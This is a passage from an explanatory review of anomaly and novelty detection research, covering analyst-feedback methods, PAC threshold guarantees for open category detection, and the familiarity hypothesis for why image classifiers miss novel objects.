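A and N are the sets of items labelled as anomalies and as nominal, with sizes |A| and |N|. The constant C_A is 100, so the penalty for an anomaly below the cut-off is much larger than for a nominal item above it. R(w) is the same two losses measured against the score that the item at the cut-off gets under the new weights. Its coefficient, C_ξ, is only 0.001 because a very large one would keep the search in regions where the analyst has already found anomalies. The last term keeps the weights close to their equal starting values, w₀.

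The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Three items pass through one small tree, every weight is −1, and q is −3.

| Item | Nodes on its path | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1, 2 | −2 | −3 |
| K | 1, 3, 4 | −3 | −3.5 |
| L | 5, 6, 7 | −3 | −3 |

The analyst looks at J, which ranks first, and labels it nominal. Its loss is −2 − (−3) = 1. Lowering the weights of nodes 1 and 2 by d each cuts the loss to 1 − 2d but adds 2d² through the last term. The total, 1 − 2d + 2d², is smallest at d = 0.5, so both weights become −1.5. K also drops because it shares node 1 with J, and the analyst sees L next. (The example leaves out R(w) and the rescaling of the weights after each round.)

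Both studies tested the method on the same eight datasets of 1,191 to 286,048 items. They again simulated the analyst, this time by revealing the true label, with a budget of 60 queries on the smaller datasets and 100 on the larger ones. In the 2016 study, the method found more anomalies than LODA without feedback on every dataset and was consistently among the best feedback methods compared. The tree version never did worse than ordinary isolation forest and sometimes found twice as many anomalies. But anomalies made up 0.9% to 7% of these datasets, far more than in most security work.

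### A simpler update

After every answer from the analyst, the method of Das and colleagues solves a new optimisation problem using all the labels so far. On a thyroid dataset, the tree version took less than a second with one label and about 40 seconds with 100. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) replaced this optimisation with a single small step.

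They gave each edge, or link between two nodes, a cost that starts at 1. An item's score is minus the total cost of its path, so a cheap path means a high score. Let φ(x) mark the edges that item x passes along, and let y be +1 if the analyst calls it an anomaly and −1 if not. The simplest version of the method, with what the study calls linear loss, keeps a running total θ for each edge and updates it by

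θ ← θ − η y φ(x), with w = max(0, θ).

The only setting to choose is the step size η, which is 1. A false alarm adds 1 to θ for every edge on its path, and a confirmed anomaly subtracts 1. If the first item is an anomaly, θ falls to 0 along its whole path, and items that share edges with it move up the list. A second version uses log-likelihood loss, which turns the scores into probabilities across the whole dataset, so lowering one item's probability raises the probabilities of others.

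Online optimisation theory guarantees that, over many rounds, the average loss gets close to that of the best fixed weights. Siddiqui and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the analyst will find more anomalies.

On six of the earlier datasets, with 100 queries each, the new method beat the older one on three, roughly matched it on two and did slightly worse on abalone (data about shellfish). Feedback sometimes more than doubled the rate of discovery. The researchers then used harder problems from the group's benchmark, with 1% anomalies and 120 to 300 datasets made from each of six parent datasets. Feedback helped on five of the six. On abalone, the linear version and the older method found fewer anomalies than isolation forest without feedback, but by less than one on average. Even the best averages stayed below 20 anomalies in 100 queries, so most of the cases the analyst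 checked were still false alarms.

The most realistic test used activity logs from three computers that a red team, a group acting as attackers, had broken into during a DARPA exercise. The table gives the average number of items (processes, files and network connections) an analyst would have to check to find the first malicious one, with the margins that Siddiqui and colleagues report.

| Computer | Items | Malicious | No feedback | Linear | Log-likelihood |
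|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 12.9 ± 6.3 |
| Host 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 ± 26.9 | 8.1 ± 1.1 | 32.2 ± 22.7 |
| Host 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 ± 1.1 | 21 ± 3.5 | 20.6 ± 3.5 |

An analyst checking items in random order would need about 1,500 to 7,200 checks on average, so the detector was already useful without feedback. The linear version then cut the work by a factor of 2 to 16. This is consistent with a talk in which Dietterich and colleagues said feedback can "double or triple" the efficiency of detection. The gain from the log-likelihood version on Host 2 is less certain because the margins overlap.

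Finding the first malicious item matters most, since it gives investigators a place to start. Even after 500 queries, the method had found at best about a quarter of the malicious items, because many of them behaved normally. Changing the weights can't fix this, since the features don't distinguish these items from normal ones.

### Does feedback narrow the search?

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried learning from confirmed anomalies alone. This worked well, and on a spam dataset it worked better than learning from all the labels. They infer that anomalies often resemble one another, so finding one helps the detector find others. But a detector that learns to look for anomalies like those already confirmed may overlook a new kind, and Dietterich's argument for using anomaly detection in safety depends on finding types of failure that nobody has seen before.

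Das continued this work after moving to Washington State University, without Dietterich as a co-author. In *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019), Das, Islam and colleagues used a version of the 2017 tree method with a budget of 300 queries on the smaller datasets. This version found up to 250% more anomalies than isolation forest without feedback, and performed about as well as the 2018 method on most datasets. They argue that asking the analyst about the top-ranked item works because equal weights are already nearly right. This puts the top items close to the boundary between anomalies and nominal points, where either label is informative.

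In the same study, steering the search with feedback sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When the simulated analyst accepted only one of the two anomaly classes in the abalone dataset, the detector found more of that class. On one class in a yeast dataset, feedback helped at first, but isolation forest without feedback later overtook the method with feedback. That method quickly found the anomalies that formed a cluster, but the rest were scattered among nominal points, where each false alarm lowered the scores of nearby anomalies.

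One remedy is to show the analyst more varied items. Das, Islam and colleagues took the ten top-ranked items, found a small set of boxes that covered them, and showed the analyst three items from boxes that overlapped as little as possible. On most datasets, these batches contained more classes than the top three items did, and the analyst found about as many anomalies overall. The boxes can also serve as short descriptions of the anomalies. But the method only chooses among items near the top of the ranking, so it can't help with a new kind of anomaly that scores low.

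### Evidence from real experts

The best evidence from human analysts comes from astronomy. In *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019), Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, including Das, applied the 2017 method to 1,999 objects from a supernova catalogue. Two supernova experts who had not helped develop the method investigated the candidates and consulted the literature on each. With their feedback, the method found about 80% more true anomalies among 40 candidates than isolation forest alone. The result supports the simulations, but it comes from two specialists and one small dataset, and the study didn't test whether explanations help.

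The experts counted misclassified objects and unusual supernovae as anomalies, and Ishida and colleagues stress that the definition depends on the researcher's goals. *Supernova search with active learning in ZTF DR3* (2022) deliberately used this flexibility to turn the anomaly detector into a search tool for a known kind of object. The search covered about 26.5 million light curves (records of an object's brightness over time). An expert judged 30 objects in each field of the sky and answered "yes" only to those that looked like supernovae.

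Astronomers now use the approach routinely. The Fink system, which Pruzhinskaya and colleagues describe, uses isolation forest to rank each night's alerts from a sky survey and sends experts the ten most anomalous. The experts reply through a messaging app, and the team uses the method of Das and colleagues to retrain the model on their answers. In its first year, the system found 33 supernovae, 30 of them previously unreported, and nine new dwarf novae, a type of star that flares up repeatedly. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the feedback contributed.

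Such a system needs experts who have time to examine the candidates. They can study ten a night because a wrong answer does little harm and most objects can wait a few hours. A person who has to respond to a self-driving car's alarm within seconds can't label a hundred examples first, although engineers could label recordings from the road afterwards.

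## Can a classifier reliably notice objects of a new kind?

Dietterich's group uses the term "open category detection" for flagging objects from categories absent in training while classifying the rest as usual. In a car, the alarm has to work the first time a new kind of object appears, so engineers have to choose its threshold before they have seen the objects it is meant to detect.

Engineers can easily set a threshold for a given false alarm rate, such as 5%, by scoring a set of known objects and picking the score that only 5% of them exceed. For safety, the share of novel objects that the detector misses matters more. Measuring that share seems to require labelled examples of novel objects, but if engineers had those, they could train the classifier to recognize the new categories.

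### Setting a threshold without labelled examples

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, got round this problem with a second sample of data. Their method needs:

1. a clean sample, which contains only objects from the known categories;
2. a mixed sample, which contains known and novel objects without labels;
3. the share α of novel objects in the mixed sample, or an upper bound on it.

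In the stream survey, the clean sample would be the labelled insects and the mixed sample would be a fresh catch. Biologists may know roughly how much of a catch comes from outside the listed taxa.

The method scores every object with an anomaly detector trained on the clean sample. Let F_0(x) be the share of known objects that score x or less, and let F_m(x) and F_a(x) be the same shares for the mixed sample and for novel objects. Because the mixed sample is a blend of the two kinds,

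F_m = (1 − α)F_0 + αF_a, and so F_a = (F_m − (1 − α)F_0) / α.

Engineers can estimate everything on the right-hand side without any labelled novel objects. The algorithm then picks the highest threshold at which F_a is no more than q, the share of novel objects the user is willing to miss.

Suppose that 10% of the mixed sample is novel. At some score, F_0 is 0.80 and F_m is 0.725. Then F_a = (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.80) / 0.1 = 0.05. A threshold at that score catches 95% of the novel objects and flags 20% of the known ones.

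The method can reach the chosen detection rate with any detector, but the false alarm rate depends on how well the detector separates novel objects from known ones. If a detector scored both alike, catching 95% of the novel objects would mean flagging 95% of the known ones too.

### How much data the guarantee takes

Real samples give only estimates of F_0 and F_m, and dividing by α magnifies their errors. If the estimate of F_m in the example were 0.730 instead of 0.725, the estimate of F_a would double to 0.10. When only 1% of the objects are novel, the same error has ten times the effect.

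Liu and colleagues proved how much data is enough. With n points in each sample, the threshold catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of novel objects, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)².

The proof uses a standard inequality that limits the largest gap between a curve estimated from a sample and the true curve. If the gaps for F_0 and F_m are both at most αε/(2 − α), the error in F_a is at most ε. With α at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, both estimated curves have to be within about a quarter of a percentage point of the true curves everywhere.

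For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 315,000 points per sample when 10% of the objects are novel, and about 35 million when 1% are. If q is also 0.05, the theorem guarantees a detection rate of 90%.

In practice the method needs far less data. The researchers tested it with isolation forest on artificial data with nine features, where novel points had unusually high values on three or four of those features. They set q at 0.05, so a perfectly placed threshold would catch 95% of novel points. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

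| Share of novel points | Points the theorem requires | Caught with 1,000 points | Caught with 10,000 points | False alarm rate with 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 | 95.1% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 71,000 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 315,000 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 92.3% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 35 million | 88.4% | 91.8% | 5.4% |

The theorem's bound is loose. With 10,000 points and 10% novel objects, it guarantees a detection rate of only about 67%, but 95 of the 100 runs reached at least 92%. With the same number of points but 1% novel objects, it guarantees nothing, yet 95 of the runs reached at least 85%. However, the average detection rates for rare novelties fall short of the target, and a user who relies on them is relying on good results from one artificial problem, without a proof.

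Some of the difficulty of noticing rare objects is probably unavoidable. Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, studied the more basic problem of establishing whether a sample contains any anomalies at all. They ran more than three million statistical tests on synthetic data, comparing detectors' scores on clean samples with their scores on samples that included anomalies. To have an even chance of confirming that anomalies were present, they needed at least about c/α² points, where α is the fraction of points that are anomalies and c ranged from about 2 for the best detector to 30 for the worst. With c at 10, that is 1,000 points when 10% are anomalies, 100,000 when 1% are, and 10 million when 0.1% are.

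This rule is empirical, but the proven guarantee depends on α in the same way. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while the effect of novel objects on the mixed sample shrinks in proportion to their share. A tighter proof might lower the figures in the table, but objects half as common would probably still require four times as much data. The method of Liu and colleagues has one advantage over the statistical tests, because the user supplies the share of the sample that is novel.

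On real data, false alarms were often the bigger problem. In the 2018 study, the false alarm rate on six standard datasets ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. In an extended version of that study, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) used somewhat different datasets and sample sizes and found rates from 0.06% to 85.05%. Detection rates came close to 95% on the largest datasets. Only a better detector can prevent false alarm rates as high as 85.05%.

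### What the guarantee assumes

The user has to know α or an upper bound on it. If the bound is too high, the guarantee still holds as long as novel objects don't tend to score lower than known ones. But the threshold drops, so false alarms rise. In the 2022 experiments, overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the detection rate by up to 4.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by up to 24.6.

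Estimating α from the data is hard in principle, because some novel objects may look exactly like known ones, so any mixture could have a larger novel share than it appears to. Earlier theoretical work had shown that no method can give a useful upper bound on α without further assumptions about the data. Liu and colleagues tested nine ways to estimate α, and several worked well given enough data. They advise computing three of the estimates and using a method called C-ROC if the three disagree. But C-ROC tended to underestimate α in their tests. An underestimate sets the threshold too high and lets more novel objects through, so a user who estimates α this way no longer has a guarantee.

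For safety, the most important assumption is that future novel objects come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. The proportion of novel objects can change as long as the mix of kinds among them stays the same. This is plausible for a stream survey, where next year's unlisted insects, leaves and trash will resemble this year's. It is much less plausible for a car, which can encounter newly invented objects. Dietterich's example is the Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel. A mixed sample of road scenes from before its invention contains no Onewheels, so the guarantee does not cover them. Liu and colleagues say the guarantee also makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose what to present.

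Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all novel objects. If one dangerous kind makes up 3% of them, a detector can miss every example of it and still catch 95% overall.

These conditions reconcile two of Dietterich's statements. In the interview on Kumar's page, he says the group can guarantee "with high probability, that we can find 99%" of new objects. In his 2025 talk, he says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. The 99% refers to objects drawn from the same source as the mixed sample, while "all novelty" includes things that no sample has ever contained. Even for the narrower guarantee of 99% detection, the theorem requires more than 7.8 million points per sample with 10% novel objects and δ at 0.05, far more than the group used in any of its experiments.

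### Why outlier methods fail on images

The guarantee doesn't limit the false alarm rate, which depends on the detector, and the detectors performed poorly on photographs. A neural network that classifies images first turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and then combines these into a score for each class, called a logit. The obvious way to find novel objects is to run an ordinary anomaly detector on the features.

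In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) tested anomaly detectors on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. He trained a network on 80 of the classes and treated the other 20 as novel, using five different splits. Isolation forest, the best detector overall in the group's benchmarks, had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance (0.5). Local outlier factor scored 0.44, so it tended to rank novel objects as more ordinary than known ones.

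The largest logit did better, with an AUC of 0.72. This score treats an image as novel if no class gets a high logit. It also beat the classifier's highest probability, which scored 0.68. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 4 give the same probabilities as 9 and 1. The largest logit still reflects the weaker total evidence in the second case.

Garrepalli also measured how much better a score could do with the same features. He trained a classifier on labelled examples of both known and novel classes, which no real system would have, and it reached 0.80. Training the network itself on all 100 classes as well raised this only to 0.82. On CIFAR-10, a simpler collection of ten classes, the same kind of classifier reached 0.91, against 0.78 for the largest logit. The features therefore contained useful information that none of the practical scores captured.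 His networks classified only about 56% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, so better networks might have done better on both tasks.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation for why the largest logit works as a novelty score. Most features respond to some pattern in the image, such as an ear or a wheel, and a class's logit is a weighted sum of them. A novel object contains fewer of the patterns the network has learned, so it activates fewer features and every logit stays low. On this view, the score detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

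This would also explain why outlier methods fail. In a network trained on six classes from CIFAR-10, images of known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of novel objects about six. Training had moved the known classes outward into separate clusters, while most novel objects stayed near the centre of the data and so were not outliers.

To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background. They used photographs from a collection called PASCAL VOC, in which people have marked the outline of each object, with eight known and seven novel classes. The experiment had three steps:

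1. They blurred the object in each picture of a known class and left the background sharp.
2. They recorded which features became weaker or stronger. A feature that weakens responds to something on the object.
3. They took 857 pictures of novel objects and calculated how much each type of feature lowered the logit, compared with its average for known objects.

Features that respond to the object and count in favour of a class explained almost all the variation in the novelty score. In the picture with the highest novelty score, these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and all other features together lowered it by 1.3.

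A logit can also fall because the network detects something that counts against a class, such as a wheel when the class is "dog", but features of this type contributed almost nothing. The method may miss features that respond to shape, because blurring leaves the object's outline intact.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis:

- **The largest logit should beat a distance measure.** They compared it with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. The largest logit won on all five datasets, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.45 to 0.63.
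- **Hiding a known object should make it look novel.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUC for telling known from novel fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on extra classes should help.** With ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.76. It rose to 0.89 when they also trained the network on the other 80 classes.

The results support the hypothesis to different degrees. The first adds little, because researchers already knew that distance measures did badly on learned features. Many theories would predict that more training classes produce better features, so that result is also weak support. The blurring result is more specific, because it concerns an error that a true novelty detector need not make.

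Dietterich illustrates the opposite error with a thought experiment about an elephant that has wings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trunk adds 4 to the elephant logit, ears add 3 and tusks add 2, and that the system flags anything below 5. An ordinary elephant scores 9, and so does a winged one, because the elephant class gives no weight to wings. The system therefore accepts the winged elephant as an elephant. But it flags an elephant standing behind a wall with only its ears showing, which scores 3. Partly hidden objects like this are common on roads.

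Dietterich and Guyer point out that a novel object also goes unnoticed when it appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object produces a high logit. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. They also expect that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by altering the image to raise one of the logits.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) later described an error that fits the hypothesis, the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently confuse novel categories with very similar known ones. A new species of sparrow, for example, has nearly all the features of a known sparrow, so the logit for the known species should be high. Dietterich and Guyer's results show the same pattern. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the largest logit had an AUC of 0.82 when the novel classes were easy and 0.73 when they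 were hard.

### Can larger vision models close the gap?

These experiments used small networks by current standards, and most of the networks were trained only on the classes they had to recognise. Large pretrained vision models learn from far broader collections of images, so Dietterich expects such a model to have the features to represent a Onewheel and distinguish it from everything else, even if it has never seen one. The experiment with 80 extra classes applied the same idea on a smaller scale. By 2025, Dietterich credited these models with major improvements in detecting anomalies in images, though he gives no figures in his talk.

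In Dietterich's 2024 survey of the field, detectors that used a classifier's largest logit to tell known objects from novel ones had AUCs from 0.73 to 0.91. If the scores of known and novel objects both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 would flag about 40% of known objects in order to catch 95% of novel ones. Reducing that 40% to 5% would require an AUC of about 0.99.

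High scores for pretrained models can also be misleading. Dietterich and Guyer kept the ten novel classes out of the extra training data, so those classes were new to the network. But a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen most of the objects that a benchmark labels as novel. It may separate them well for that reason, and its score would then be little evidence of how well it would detect something that did not exist when it was trained.

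Better features may not remove the errors that the familiarity hypothesis predicts, either. Dietterich repeated the analysis of which features lower the logit on vision transformers, the type of network behind many large vision models, and reports similar results. In the experiment with extra classes, novel objects still activated fewer features than known ones. The Mahalanobis method reached only 0.59 there, so the richer features had not made distance measures competitive. As long as the score is the largest logit, a model that can represent wings will still not use them when it scores an elephant.

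Dietterich therefore concludes that detecting novelty itself requires a measure of distance, or a model of which features occur together. In the abstract of a talk at Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, he suggests that this may become possible if networks learn to describe objects by separate attributes. Outlier detection could then work on images much as it does on tables of data, and an elephant with wings would stand out as a rare combination of attributes. Dietterich and Guyer also propose training a detector to find any interesting region of an image. If such a region activates fewer familiar features than expected, it may contain something new.
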